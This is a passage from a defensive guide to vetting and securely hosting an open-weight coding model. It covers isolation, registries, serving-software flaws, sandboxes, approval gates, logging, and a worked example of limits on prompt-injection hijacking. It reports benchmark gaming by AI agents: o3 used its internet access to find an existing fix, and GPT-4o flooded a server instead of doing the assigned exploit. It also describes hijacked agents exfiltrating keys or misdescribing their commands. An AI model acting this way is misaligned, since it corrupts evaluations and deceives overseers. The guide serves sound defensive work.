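The test environment starts as the isolated machine from the file check and grows to include the fake repository, tools and test server for the hijacking tests. It needs strict limits because agents sometimes solve tasks in unplanned ways. In November 2025, CAISI reported examples from the logs of its own agent tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, agents had internet access so that they could install packages. In two of 498 tasks, OpenAI's o3 used that access to find a newer version of the software and read how someone had already fixed the bug. In another test, GPT-4o was supposed to take down a server by exploiting a particular flaw, but it flooded the server with random data instead.

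Both shortcuts spoil the measurement, and the second could cause serious damage if the test machine can reach the company's own servers. The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is further evidence that test environments need strong isolation.

Once the model has passed, a reviewer signs the package and puts it in the internal registry. NCSC New Zealand recommends keeping such a registry of the specific versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved. The servers should load models only from this registry, so that changes a publisher makes after the review can't reach them.

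NSA also recommends that only a few privileged people have access to the weights, and that two of them be required for any access. The main purpose is to prevent theft. Theft matters little for an unmodified open-weight model, which anyone can download, but the same rule stops a single administrator from swapping the approved copy for one that has had its refusals removed. If the company fine-tunes the model on its own code, theft becomes a concern because the fine-tuned model may reproduce parts of that code.

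The serving software runs in a container, a sealed bundle of a program and the libraries it needs, so every server has the same versions. All users and programs reach hosted models through an internal service called the model gateway. The gateway checks who is making the request, adds the company's standing instructions, forwards the request to the approved version of the model and records it. Developers should not be able to reach the model server any other way, because a direct request would skip these steps.

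A gateway also gives the security team one place to act in an emergency. The NSA advises having a way to block a suspicious user immediately and to cut all incoming connections to the model after a serious incident. The standing instructions should contain no passwords or keys, because Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that users may be able to extract them.

The last stage is the software on the developer's side, such as an editor plug-in or a command-line agent. Text going into and out of the model passes through the gateway, but the actions an agent then takes with that text may not, so this stage also needs permissions and records.

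Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list separation of duties as one defence against insiders. Here, that means the person who approves models should not also administer the servers. In a small company, the same two or three people may do everything, but they can still require a second person to confirm each change and keep a record that neither person can edit.

### Matching the hosted system to the tested one

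GLM-5.2 came in a 16-bit version and a quantised 8-bit version, known as FP8, which needs about half as much memory. CAISI hosted the FP8 version for its tests because the developer, Z.ai, seemed to serve that version to its own users. CAISI also used Z.ai's recommended settings for the system prompt, reasoning, length limits and sampling (how the model picks its words).

A badly configured model can still write fluent text, so CAISI checked for configuration errors by repeating two tests for which Z.ai had published scores. These were GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. CAISI reproduced both scores and took this as evidence that its set-up was correct and that quantisation had done little harm.

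Reproducing published scores is a good check for large errors. CAISI's GPQA score was 91.4% with a standard error of 2 points, so a loss of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed. The bigger limitation is that Z.ai had published no results on hijacking or refusals, so CAISI had nothing to reproduce for them. A model that answers science questions as well as expected may still be easier to hijack in one configuration than in another.

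The coding company can compare the hosted model with its own intake results, which are a better reference. Suppose attacks succeeded in 5% of the hijacking scenarios at intake, and the company runs 100 similar, independent scenarios on the finished system. The chance of 10 or more successes is about 3% if the rate is still 5%, and about 94% if a configuration error has raised it to 15%. It would therefore be sensible to stop and investigate at 10 successes, although this threshold would usually miss a rise from 5% to 7%.

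Several settings can cause such a change:

- Quantisation changes the weights themselves. A company that tests the 16-bit version and serves a 4-bit one is serving a model that it hasn't tested.
- Standing instructions can affect results even if they seem trivial. CAISI's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt from Z.ai that asked only for an explanation, a short answer and a confidence score.
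- The chat template should be the reviewed one from the registry, and nobody should edit it to fix a formatting problem without new tests.
- Sampling settings control how often unlikely answers appear. Suppose a model gives its next word a 95% chance of starting safe code and a 5% chance of starting an insecure version. At temperature zero it always picks the likelier word, so a test at that setting would never see the insecure version. At temperature one, about one developer in 20 would get it.
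- Tools determine what a hijacked model can do. If the company adds a tool for sending messages after the review, it also adds an attack that the review never tried.

CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers' scores, and CAISI thinks this is likely due to differences in the system prompt, agent software and token budget. A company that compares its hosted model with a published score should expect similar gaps and not assume that its copy is faulty.

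The company can record all these settings in one file, sign it and keep it in the registry with the model. The gateway should reject or overwrite any value a developer sends for a setting that developers may not change. If developers may choose the temperature, the reviewers should test the model at both ends of the permitted range.

### Flaws in the serving software

The serving software needs its own review, because some of its flaws undo the earlier checks. The file check relied on the `trust_remote_code` setting to stop Python code in a model package from running. Debian's *CVE-2026-22807* describes a flaw in several versions of vLLM that let such code run while the server was starting, whatever the setting.

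Version 0.14.0 fixed that flaw, but a company that updated to it could still have run a stranger's code. Until version 0.18.0, two of vLLM's own files for particular models switched the setting on even if the operator had explicitly switched it off, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026) covers an earlier flaw, from 2025, that got around the same setting.

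In April 2026 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, warned of a similar problem with chat templates in SGLang. SGLang's feature for ranking documents by relevance ran templates without restrictions, so a malicious template in a GGUF file could run code on the server. Normally a template can only change the text a model reads. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists version 0.5.11 as the fix.

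The table lists these and some other flaws from 2026. Its details come from CERT/CC, GitLab, NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15976* (2026) and the entries above.

| Software | Flaw | What an attacker needs | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Runs a package's Python code at start-up (CVE-2026-22807) | A malicious model package | 0.10.1 to before 0.14.0 | 0.14.0 |
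| vLLM | Runs an attacker's code before any login (CVE-2026-22778) | Access to a server that runs a video model | Before 0.14.1 | 0.14.1 |
| vLLM | Ignores the operator's refusal of Python code (CVE-2026-27893) | A malicious package of an affected type | 0.10.1 to before 0.18.0 | 0.18.0 |
| vLLM | Weak security check during loading (CVE-2026-41523) | A malicious model package | Before 0.22.0 | 0.22.0 |
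| SGLang | Runs code in a chat template (CVE-2026-5760) | A malicious model package | Before 0.5.11 | 0.5.11 |
| SGLang | Six flaws published on 30 July 2026 | In most cases, access to the server without a login | 0.5.15 and earlier for at least one | No fix at publication |

CERT/CC reports that some of the six SGLang flaws let an attacker who can reach the server run commands, and that others expose local files, access keys or the model's weights. One flaw exposes the weights if the operator has set no API keys, and another reveals keys if the operator has set only the administrator's. CERT/CC could not reach agreement with the project's maintainers before it published, although the maintainers had begun to replace pickle, whose use is behind some of SGLang's flaws. Until a fix arrives, CERT/CC advises operators to keep the server off untrusted networks and switch off the functions they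 don't use.

If the coding company's agents run on the same internal network as the model server, a hijacked agent could attack the server directly. The server should accept connections only from the gateway, and the agents should have no other route to it.

The gateway can't protect against flaws that can be exploited only through a malicious package, because the harmful code arrives with the model. The file check reduces this risk, but only if its isolated machine runs the same version of the serving software that the company will use later.

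New flaws appeared so often in 2026 that the company should expect to update its serving software several times a year. These lists don't show that vLLM and SGLang are less secure than other serving programs, since researchers look hardest at popular software. A published flaw also hasn't necessarily been exploited.

Each update also changes the system that the company tested. NSA recommends a full evaluation before an organisation redeploys a new version of a model. For an urgent fix to the serving software, it would be more sensible to run a few short tests, install the fix and finish the longer tests afterwards, because the known flaw is probably a greater risk than a partly tested fix. NSA also recommends being able to return quickly to the last working version. The company should list the model and the serving software separately in its registry. Otherwise, returning to an old model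 could also bring back an old security flaw in the software.

### Network access and credentials

Running the model in-house keeps the company's prompts and code from the model's developer, as long as nothing on the servers sends them out. It doesn't make the model's output safer. The model can still write insecure code, and a hijacked agent can do just as much damage.

The extent of that damage depends on the software around the model. Tanveer points out that a planted request to use a tool causes harm only if that software accepts the request and has permission to carry it out.

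A script from a hostile bug report can't send the developer's access key to an attacker's server if the agent's machine can't reach that server. NSA recommends firewalls with allow lists, which block every destination except those the company lists.

For the model server, that list can be empty, since the server only has to answer the gateway. An agent needs more, usually including a code-hosting site and a software package registry. Each permitted destination may allow more than the company intended. CAISI found that its agents used their access for installing packages to look up answers. An attacker could also have the agent post the stolen key on the permitted code-hosting site. A company can reduce these risks with an internal, read-only copy of the packages it uses and an account that can write only to the company's own repositories.

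Blocking traffic lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, but a persistent attacker can try many times. If a hijack works in 5% of exposures and the firewall stops nine out of ten of the resulting thefts, 0.5% of exposures end in a theft. Over 200 independent exposures, the chance of at least one theft is still about 63%. Making sure that a stolen key is of little use to the attacker is at least as important as blocking traffic.

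The Australian Signals Directorate recommends replacing permanent keys with credentials that expire when the job is complete. A key that lasts 15 minutes is useless to someone who finds it in a log the next day. Expiry offers much less protection against a script that uses the key immediately, so the key should also give access only to what the current task requires. For example, an agent fixing a bug in one repository doesn't need a key that can read the others.

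### Tools, sandboxes and approval

The same limit applies to tools. The Directorate advises organisations to give an agent an approved list of tools, in specific versions, and only the permissions its task needs. It describes an agent that installs security updates and can write almost anywhere on the company's devices. An employee outside the IT team asks it to install an update and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this, even though the employee's permissions would not.

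In the coding company's case, the agent should have no more permissions than the developer who made the request, and usually fewer. The Directorate also warns against checking permissions only when the system starts, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. The software should check permissions again for each action.

A coding agent is hard to restrict with a list of tools alone, because its most useful tool is a shell, which can run almost any program. The company can run the shell in a sandbox, a disposable container or virtual machine that holds a copy of one repository and nothing else of value. A script from a hostile bug report can then damage only that copy. The sandbox should contain none of the developer's saved passwords, and the company should delete it after each task so that a malicious program can't carry over to the next one.

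A sandbox doesn't protect against flaws in the code that the agent is supposed to send out of it. The results of the code tests show how closely developers and automatic tools need to examine the agent's changes.

A person should decide whether an agent takes an action with serious consequences. The Directorate suggests requiring approval where a mistake would do serious harm, such as when deleting important records, resetting a system or sending data out of the network. The company, not the agent, has to choose which actions need approval. If the agent decides when to ask, the hostile text that hijacks it can also stop it from asking.

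Too many requests for approval make each one less useful. If an agent takes 300 actions a day and a developer spends ten seconds on each, approving them takes 50 minutes, and most people would soon start approving without reading. Requiring approval only when the agent wants to merge code, publish a package or connect to a new network destination might produce five requests a day. The developer should see the exact command and its target, because a hijacked agent may misdescribe what it is about to do.

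The Directorate goes further and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this would rule out an agent that edits the source code of the company's main product. A July statement from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) is easier to follow, because it recommends starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before giving agents more independence and wider permissions. The coding company might first let the agent write tests in one repository, and add other repositories only after a few weeks without serious problems.

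### Separation between teams

A shared model can also expose one team's information to people who shouldn't have it. The risk comes from what the company stores around the model, such as saved conversations, an agent's long-term memory or a searchable index of documents. Using the model doesn't change its weights, so information doesn't pass between teams that way.

An index that covers the whole company could give a developer answers from files the developer can't open, so the search software should check the user's permissions before passing any document to the model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang make the general point that a protection in one place doesn't cover another, so a model that never repeats its training data can still leak documents from a search index.

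Hostile text that one developer's agent saves to memory may also hijack a colleague's agent later. Each team should have its own memory, index and gateway key. Separate keys let the security team switch off one team's agent without stopping everyone else's work. Most companies can still run one copy of the model for all teams, but if one team fine-tunes a copy on confidential code, only that team should have access to it.

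### Logs and their privacy cost

If these controls fail, the company needs a record of what happened. NSA recommends logging inputs, outputs, intermediate steps and errors, with automatic alerts for unusual behaviour. For an agent, the most useful records are the commands it ran, the files it opened and the addresses it tried to reach. A blocked connection to an unknown server may be the first sign of a hijack or of a backdoor that the intake review missed.

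The agent must not be able to change these records. The Directorate recommends that agents have no permission to write to logs, and that a person review any request to delete logs. A separate program outside the sandbox should therefore write the logs.

Agent logs can become very large, partly because an agent usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If a session has 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, saving every request in full would store about 5 million tokens, although only 100,000 of them are new. Storing only what each step added would make the log about 50 times smaller and much easier to read.

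Complete logs are also a privacy and security risk. They contain source code, customers' data, passwords that developers pasted by mistake and questions that employees might not want a manager to read. An attacker who got into the logs could learn more than from most of the company's repositories. Employees who know that someone may read every prompt may turn to an outside chatbot on their own phones, where the company has no controls.

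The NSA recommends backups that nobody can alter, especially for logs, so that an attacker can't erase the evidence. But if a developer pastes a customer's medical record into a prompt, the company may need to delete it, and an unalterable backup of the logs would keep it.

The coding company could deal with this by keeping two kinds of log. The first could record who used which model, which commands the agent ran and which connections it tried. A filter could remove passwords and keys from this log before it goes into unalterable storage for a year. The second could hold the full text of prompts and answers in an encrypted store that deletes it after 30 days, and opening the store could require a stated reason and two people's agreement. With the shorter period, investigators who discover an attack after two months will know what the agent did but not what text led it to do so. The company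 should tell its developers what it records and who can read it before they start using the model.

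## Approving, restricting and retesting a model

Before any developer uses the hosted model, someone at the coding company has to decide from the test results whether to approve it and with what restrictions. The results are hard to compare because the hash check is pass or fail, the hijacking tests produce a success rate, and the code tests produce the share of programs with flaws.

### Checks that stop the review and rates that need a limit

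Unexplained code in the package, a signature that fails verification or a working backdoor trigger should stop the review, however good the other results are. If the signature fails, the reviewer no longer knows whose files the other tests covered. Code that nobody can explain may be there to do harm. Nobody can sensibly quantify these risks, so reviewers can't weigh them against the model's better programming ability.

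Such a failure need not rule out the model permanently. The reviewer can download the package again or replace a file, then restart the check. A missing signature is much less serious than a failed one, and a company that insisted on signatures would probably have few models to choose from.

Rates need a limit instead. For hijacking, the limit should depend on how much damage a successful attack could do. For code flaws, it is better to compare the new model with the one already in use, because developers will keep using the old one if the company rejects the new one. DoorDash made this kind of comparison when it tested a new code review system that sent harder tasks to an American frontier model and simpler ones to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to a July letter to the company from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026). By DoorDash's account, the new system beat the one it replaced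 on the company's own coding benchmark and cost less. The committee added that a meaningful evaluation has to cover more than benchmark performance and cost.

The company should write down its limits before it sees any results, since it will otherwise be tempted to set them where the new model passes. A good model tested against ten limits may narrowly miss one by chance, so a sensible rule is to allow one retest with new samples after a narrow failure and to accept its result.

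### Why one overall score hides failures

Suppose a company scores each of the six review steps from 0 to 100 and averages the scores. A model with malware in its package gets 0 on the file check and 96 on each of the other five steps, for an average of 80. An unremarkable but harmless model that gets 80 on every step has the same average.

Giving the file check more weight would help in this case, but any set of weights fixes a trade-off between different risks, such as how many extra hijacks the company would accept for fewer code flaws. A trade-off that is reasonable for a chat window would be reckless for an agent that holds access keys.

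Averages do work for some results. CAISI combines its capability tests into one number per model, using a method from school testing. The chance that a model solves a task is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

where *θ* is the model's ability and *δ* is the task's difficulty. CAISI fitted this to 15 benchmarks and 35 models and found that it predicted results well. The formula assumes that a model with higher ability is more likely to solve every task.

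CAISI reports hijacking and refusals separately. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but never refused to build an exploit, and a single security score would have hidden that difference.

So the decision rule should be a list of conditions that a model has to meet, with a separate list for each use.

### Who decides, and who accepts the remaining risk

The engineer who proposed the model wants it approved, and the reviewers may not know how much the business needs it, so neither should decide alone. Bank regulators use the term "effective challenge" for review by informed people who are independent enough to object and senior enough to get changes made. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), American regulators kept this idea when they revised their guidance in April, although the revised version excludes generative AI and agents.

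In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, published a framework for its examiners that does cover them. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by what could happen if it fails, how much it may do on its own and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, one model can warrant different decisions for different uses.

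The person who would have to answer for any damage should be the one who accepts the remaining risk. That might be the head of engineering for a chat window, but it should be an executive for an agent that can change the company's main product. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide, recommends using a risk register, a running list of known risks, to feed technology risks into the overall picture that senior leaders use. Each accepted risk in the register should have an owner and an expiry date, so that someone has to review it. Nobody should be allowed to accept a failed signature check or unexplained code.

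The letter to DoorDash is a request to one company, but its questions make a good form for the record. For each model, the committees wanted the following:

- the developer, exact version, quantisation, source and hash
- the purpose, date of first use and hosting arrangement
- the tests and their results
- the person or body responsible for the decision
- any plan for suspending or replacing the model

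For every kind of test that DoorDash had not done, the committees also asked whether the test was irrelevant, the company had relied on someone else's test, it had accepted the risk, or another control addressed the risk. This is worth copying, because otherwise a later reader may assume that a blank entry means the model passed.

### A worked example

This example and all its numbers are invented. The coding company has 400 developers, who use an older model for chat and code suggestions. It wants to replace that model with a newer open-weight one and to let the new model work as an agent too.

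| Test | Limit set beforehand | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Every file matches the developer's release | All files match except the chat template; the developer doesn't sign its packages | Passed after replacement |
| Files | No unexplained code and nothing odd during loading | The template contained a condition that nobody could explain; no other findings | Passed after replacement |
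| Hidden triggers | No working trigger | None found in a trigger scan and 2,000 requests with the company's own names and paths | Nothing found |
| Hijacking, public attacks | 1% at most, with 95% confidence | 0 of 300 | Passed |
| Hijacking, adaptive attacks | 5% at most, with 95% confidence | 12 of 100 | Failed |
| Malicious requests | None for internal use | Refused 27 of 30, or 16 of 30 with jailbreaks in conversation | Recorded |
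| Legitimate security requests | No more refusals than the current model | Refused 4 of 200; the current model refused 11 | Passed |
| Code flaws | At most 5 points worse than the current model | 270 of 1,000 programs flawed for each model | Passed |
| Invented packages | No more than the current model | In 12 of 1,000 programs; the current model had 15 | Passed |
| Paired prompts | No significant gap between customers | None after correction for the number of customers | Passed |

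The engineer had downloaded a stranger's re-upload, advertised as having a template that worked better with the company's editor. Since every other file matched the developer's release, the reviewers restored the developer's template, repeated the file check and used that template in all later tests. The record should still show the original failure, because readers who saw only "passed" would not know that someone had altered the package. The company also has good reason to block further downloads from that account.

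Finding no trigger doesn't clear the model, so the head of engineering accepts the remaining risk for one year.

The two flaw rates are equal, but the true rates may not be. With 1,000 independent programs from each model, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.27 × 0.73 / 1,000) ≈ 0.039

or about 4 points. The new model might therefore be up to 4 points worse, which is within the limit. More than a quarter of its programs are still flawed, so the company needs the same checks on its code as before.

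The hijacking results show how pooling can mislead. Together they give 12 successes in 400 attacks, or 3%, which is well below 5%. If the testers had run 900 public attacks instead of 300, the pooled rate would have been 1.2% with no change in the model. The 12% rate applies to an attacker who is willing to tailor an attack. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 20%, so the failure is too clear to justify a retest.

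The 5% limit came from a rough calculation. Let *p* be the success rate of a tailored attack, *b* the share of successful hijacks that the hosting controls stop before any damage, and *n* the number of hostile texts that the agents read in a year. With the controls included, the formula for repeated exposures gives the chance of at least one damaging hijack in a year:

1 − [1 − *p*(1 − *b*)]ⁿ

The company guessed that its agents would read 20 tailored attacks a year and that its controls would stop 90% of hijacks. It was willing to accept a 10% chance of damage. Under these assumptions, the highest acceptable attack success rate, *p*, is about 5%. A test of 100 attacks can establish with 95% confidence that a model is below this limit only if at most one attack succeeds.

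At the measured 12%, the chance of damage is about 21% a year. The figure of 20 attacks a year is the weakest part of the calculation. With 100 attacks a year, the chance would be about 70%.

The company can now make a separate decision for each use:

| Use | Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Chat without tools | Approve for all 400 developers | The chat window loads nothing from the web; users get a short note on the model's limits |
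| Code suggestions | Approve for all 400 developers | The tool reads only the company's own repositories; every change gets a security scan; a second developer reads changes to login, payment and encryption code; someone checks each new package |
| Agent with credentials | Refuse | 20 developers may try it in a sandbox without credentials or internet access |

Hijacking matters little for chat without tools, but it can still leak data if the chat window loads images automatically. A hijacked answer can include an image address that contains part of the conversation, and loading the image sends that text to the attacker. The condition about the web prevents this leak.

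If a code-suggestion tool is hijacked, the worst it can do directly is suggest bad code. The company already has to catch bad code, given the flaw rate, and keeping outsiders' text away from the tool makes hijacks less likely.

The company can change the decision on the agent either by waiting for a model or defence that passes the adaptive test or by strengthening its controls. The measured result is compatible with a true hijack rate of up to about 19%, at the same one-sided 95% confidence level used for the limit. At that rate, the controls would have to stop about 97% of hijacks to meet the original target. Removing the agent's power to do serious damage is probably easier than proving that a filter stops 97% of hijacks.

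The sandbox trial can show whether the agent is useful and whether developers can work within the restrictions, but not whether the agent resists hijacking. If nobody attacks it, even a vulnerable model will probably go three months without an incident.

All three decisions cover internal use only. The model refused barely half of the malicious requests when the tester used jailbreaks in conversation, so offering it to customers would need a new decision.

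### What reopens the review

An approval applies to the system that the company tested, so a change to any part of that system can reopen the approval decision. Most changes affect only some of the test results, so repeating every test each time would be wasteful.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights, including further training | Everything |
| New quantisation | The file check and trigger search on the new files; shorter hijacking, refusal and code tests |
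| New chat template | The line-by-line comparison; shorter hijacking, refusal and code tests |
| New serving software | A check for known flaws, a load on the isolated machine and the regression tests |
| New standing instructions or sampling settings | The regression tests |
| New tools or permissions | Hijacking tests that use them, and the decision about that use |
| A new kind of attack | The hijacking or refusal tests, with that attack added |

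New attacks are the easiest item to overlook because nothing inside the company has changed. The result of zero successes in 300 public attacks doesn't cover an attack published next month. NIST's catalogue of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, can serve as a checklist. NIST (2026) released a new draft on 9 November, with an index of attacks on agents, and is taking comments until 18 December. The company could go through the index twice a year and mark which attacks its tests include.

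News about the developer can also be a reason to reconsider the decision. The letter to DoorDash asks for the company's rules on re-evaluating a model when the developer's ownership, legal status or affiliations change. Such news doesn't alter files a company already holds, so repeating the tests would achieve little, but the company does need to decide whether it still wants to depend on that developer.

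### Regression tests and monitoring

A regression test repeats a fixed set of tasks after a change to see whether anything got worse. The coding company could keep 200 hijacking scenarios, 200 coding tasks and 100 requests like those its security staff make, and run them overnight before every update.

Using the same scenarios each time makes small changes easier to notice. Suppose 5 of the 200 attacks succeeded before an update and 13 succeed after it. Three attacks worked both times, two stopped working and ten started working. If the update made no difference, each of those 12 changes would be equally likely in either direction, and the chance of ten or more being attacks that started working would be about 2%. The company should hold the update back and investigate. It should also run the set twice without an update to learn how many results change anyway, because a model's answers vary.

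A fixed set of test scenarios can show how a system's behavior has changed, but not whether the system is safe. The company should keep its scenarios private, so that they don't end up in a new model's training data, and replace some of them every few months. It should also run the new scenarios on the old system, so that the next comparison has a baseline.

If a hosted model's behaviour changes between updates, the cause is probably the settings or what people send it. Sending the model a few dozen fixed requests every morning, with sampling set to pick the most likely word, will often reveal a changed setting before a developer notices it.

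Monitoring for hijacks is harder because the security team doesn't know how many hostile texts the agents read. Without that number, *n*, it can't use the 3/*n* rule to estimate a rate if it sees no successful hijack in a month. The team can set *n* itself by planting harmless test instructions in issues and documents that the agents will read, much as companies send fake phishing emails to their staff. An agent that follows a test instruction contacts an internal server, which records the event.

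The company should decide in advance how to respond to each finding. After a confirmed hijack, it should suspend agent use the same day but can let chat continue. If the code the model writes starts to contain more flaws, closer review of that code might be enough until someone finds the cause.

### Withdrawal and replacement

Switching a model off is quick if all requests pass through the gateway, but replacing it can take much longer. DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded model could take up to six months. A developer who uses a chat window can switch to another model the same afternoon, but a system built around one model probably has prompts written for it, software that depends on its output format and perhaps extra training on the company's data. Engineers have to redo and retest all of this for the replacement.

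If a model has a serious flaw and would take six months to replace, the company has to choose between using it under tighter restrictions and doing without it. The company should make that choice when it approves the model, because people choose badly during an incident. For each embedded use, the record could list the fallback, the longest interruption the business can tolerate and the estimated time to replace the model. If replacement would take 26 weeks and the business can tolerate an interruption of only one week, the company needs a fallback that is ready to run.

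The model the company has just replaced is often the cheapest fallback, if someone keeps its package and runs the regression tests on it. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state. But an older version from the same developer may share the current model's flaw, and it won't help if the problem is the developer's legal status. A second approved model from another developer covers both cases. Running a small part of the real work on it each month would show whether it still works as a replacement.

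Companies may have to withdraw a model for reasons unrelated to its behaviour. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that new licences for some Chinese models require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company can usually keep running a version it has already downloaded under the old terms, but may have to go without the developer's later improvements.

Withdrawal also has to cover every copy of the model. A team may have fine-tuned it or built it into a tool under another name, so the registry should link each derived model to its parent. ETSI requires organisations to securely delete the relevant data and configuration details when they retire a model. It would still be sensible to keep the approval record and one offline copy of the original weights, in case investigators need to reproduce an incident.

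### What official frameworks ask of an organisation acquiring a model

*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, July 2024) is NIST's generative AI profile, a voluntary companion to its general framework. Its many suggestions for organisations include setting minimum thresholds for a go or no-go decision, reassessing an outside model before using it for a purpose the first tests didn't cover, and planning a fallback. NIST was revising the general framework by June 2026, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, so the profile may change too.

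Readers looking for newer American documents may also need to search for "super intelligence". Dickey's *AI by any other name* explains that on 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The OCC's November framework uses it throughout, including for ordinary chatbots.

DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, published its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* in January 2025. Compliance is voluntary, according to Hunton's *UK Publishes AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Implementation Guide*. The government submitted the code to ETSI, a European standards body, as the basis for an international standard, and promised to update the code to match that standard. The code's page listed no update as of May 2026, so a company that wants the latest wording should use ETSI's version.

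ETSI adopted its version as a full European standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it, and iTeh Standards' *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) shows that Slovenia's did so in January. Customers can write the standard into contracts and regulators can refer to it, but national adoption doesn't make it law.

The standard makes demands on "system operators", which include any business that runs an AI model on its own infrastructure. An operator that wants to comply has to do the following:

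- assess the security risks of any outside component
- rerun evaluations on a released model that it intends to use
- test the system before deployment
- justify in writing the use of a poorly documented or poorly secured model, add controls to compensate and share the document with users
- keep an inventory of its AI assets, log what the system and its users do, and maintain plans for incidents and recovery
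- tell users before it updates a model

Using independent security testers is only a recommendation. ETSI also only recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model that needs new tests. It counts anyone who adapts a model as a developer, so the coding company would count as one if it fine-tuned the model.

Under the demand to rerun evaluations, citing the developer's or CAISI's scores is not enough. Many open-weight models come with little information about their training data, so they would probably need the written justification too.

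None of the three documents gives a pass mark. A company could satisfy ETSI's testing requirements with a model that attackers hijack in 12% of trials, as long as the company had assessed the risk and applied controls in line with its own tolerance. ETSI warns that more risk will remain in AI systems even after an organisation has applied controls. A company can use the documents to check that it hasn't missed a step, but it has to work out its own limits.

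### The cost of review and the pull of unapproved models

In the same invented example, suppose the full review takes 240 hours of staff time spread over six weeks, and the new model would save each of the 400 developers five minutes a day compared with the old one. Each working day of delay then loses about 33 hours of developer time. After eight working days, the total lost is more than the review's 240 hours, and after six weeks it is about 1,000 hours. This loss depends on the new model actually saving time, and developers' enthusiasm is weak evidence of how much it would save.

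Slow approval can also lead developers to bypass the review, and then even a strict review doesn't protect them. Developers who can't get a model from the company may download one themselves, which skips the file check, or paste source code into a public chatbot, which sends the code outside the company. It's hard to know how often slow approval causes this, since people who break a rule rarely report it, but doing either takes only minutes.

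This is a good reason to speed up the review, but not to skip it. The checks that protect the company from a hostile package take a day or two. The company could approve chat after the identity and file checks and a short set of ordinary requests, code suggestions after the code tests, and agents last. In the example, developers would have chat within the first week and wait only for the riskiest use.

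Banks have a similar arrangement for other kinds of model. FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* says that banks should generally validate a model before first use, but may start earlier if the need is urgent and they add compensating controls. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* notes that the same guidance recognises the risk of not using models.

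Engineers also need somewhere to try models that may never be reviewed. IANS reports that DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. Fully reviewing every such experiment would be excessive. Engineers can compare models safely on an isolated machine with public code and no credentials, and the company can then review only the models they want to use for real work.

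Buying red teaming from a vendor may save less time than expected. OpenAI restricts its managed red teaming service to assets that the customer owns or has express authority to test, and bars customers from using it to find flaws in third-party code without OpenAI's written permission. A company should check whether someone else's open-weight model qualifies before planning to rely on such a service. OpenAI also points to Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool that a company can run itself.

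Retesting can take more staff time over a year than the first review. Repeating a full 240-hour review for each of six updates to the serving software would take 1,440 hours. If the company ran only regression tests, and these took ten hours of staff time per update, the total would be 60 hours. A company that required the full review every time would probably start delaying security updates, which could leave its servers open to attack.

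## Whether the developer's country should decide

None of the coding company's limits depended on where the model's developer was based. If the developer were Chinese and the model passed every test, some American lawmakers would still tell the company to choose another model, because they doubt that testing can make up for the Chinese state's power over the developer. Their opponents answer that a company running the model on its own servers has already removed much of the danger.

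### The case for exclusion

In *Beijing's AI Playbook*, the House Homeland Security Committee makes a detailed case for restrictions. It argues that a company adopting a model also takes in the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it, and that more and more developers "answer to Beijing". On this view, a developer's good reputation offers little protection, because the state could tell the developer to alter its next release.

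Testing might catch such an alteration, but the report found that Chinese models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Senator Tom Cotton made a similar point about backdoors in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, writing that "auditing produces limited assurances". Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors* reports that Cotton wants to bar government agencies and their contractors from using Chinese models. His premise about auditing is sound, since published methods for finding backdoors miss some even in researchers' own tests.

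The committee also worries about dependence and compares AI models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but American carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The committee expects models to be harder to trace than radios, because a company can download a model once, rename it and build it into other products.

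The report presents the low prices as deliberate policy. State investment funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers survive heavy losses. Researchers at a Chinese state academy have described a strategy of pairing cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

Some of the report's complaints don't concern the safety of the company using the model. For example, it describes an attacker who used a DeepSeek model to break into South Korean banks. A bank that refused to use DeepSeek would be no safer from that attacker. The committee also objects to the copying of American models' outputs. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes a September advisory in which American agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting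 billions of tokens this way. A government may want to punish such copying by refusing to buy the companies' models, but the copying isn't evidence that a downloaded model is unsafe.

### What the committees propose

The report makes 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones:

- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
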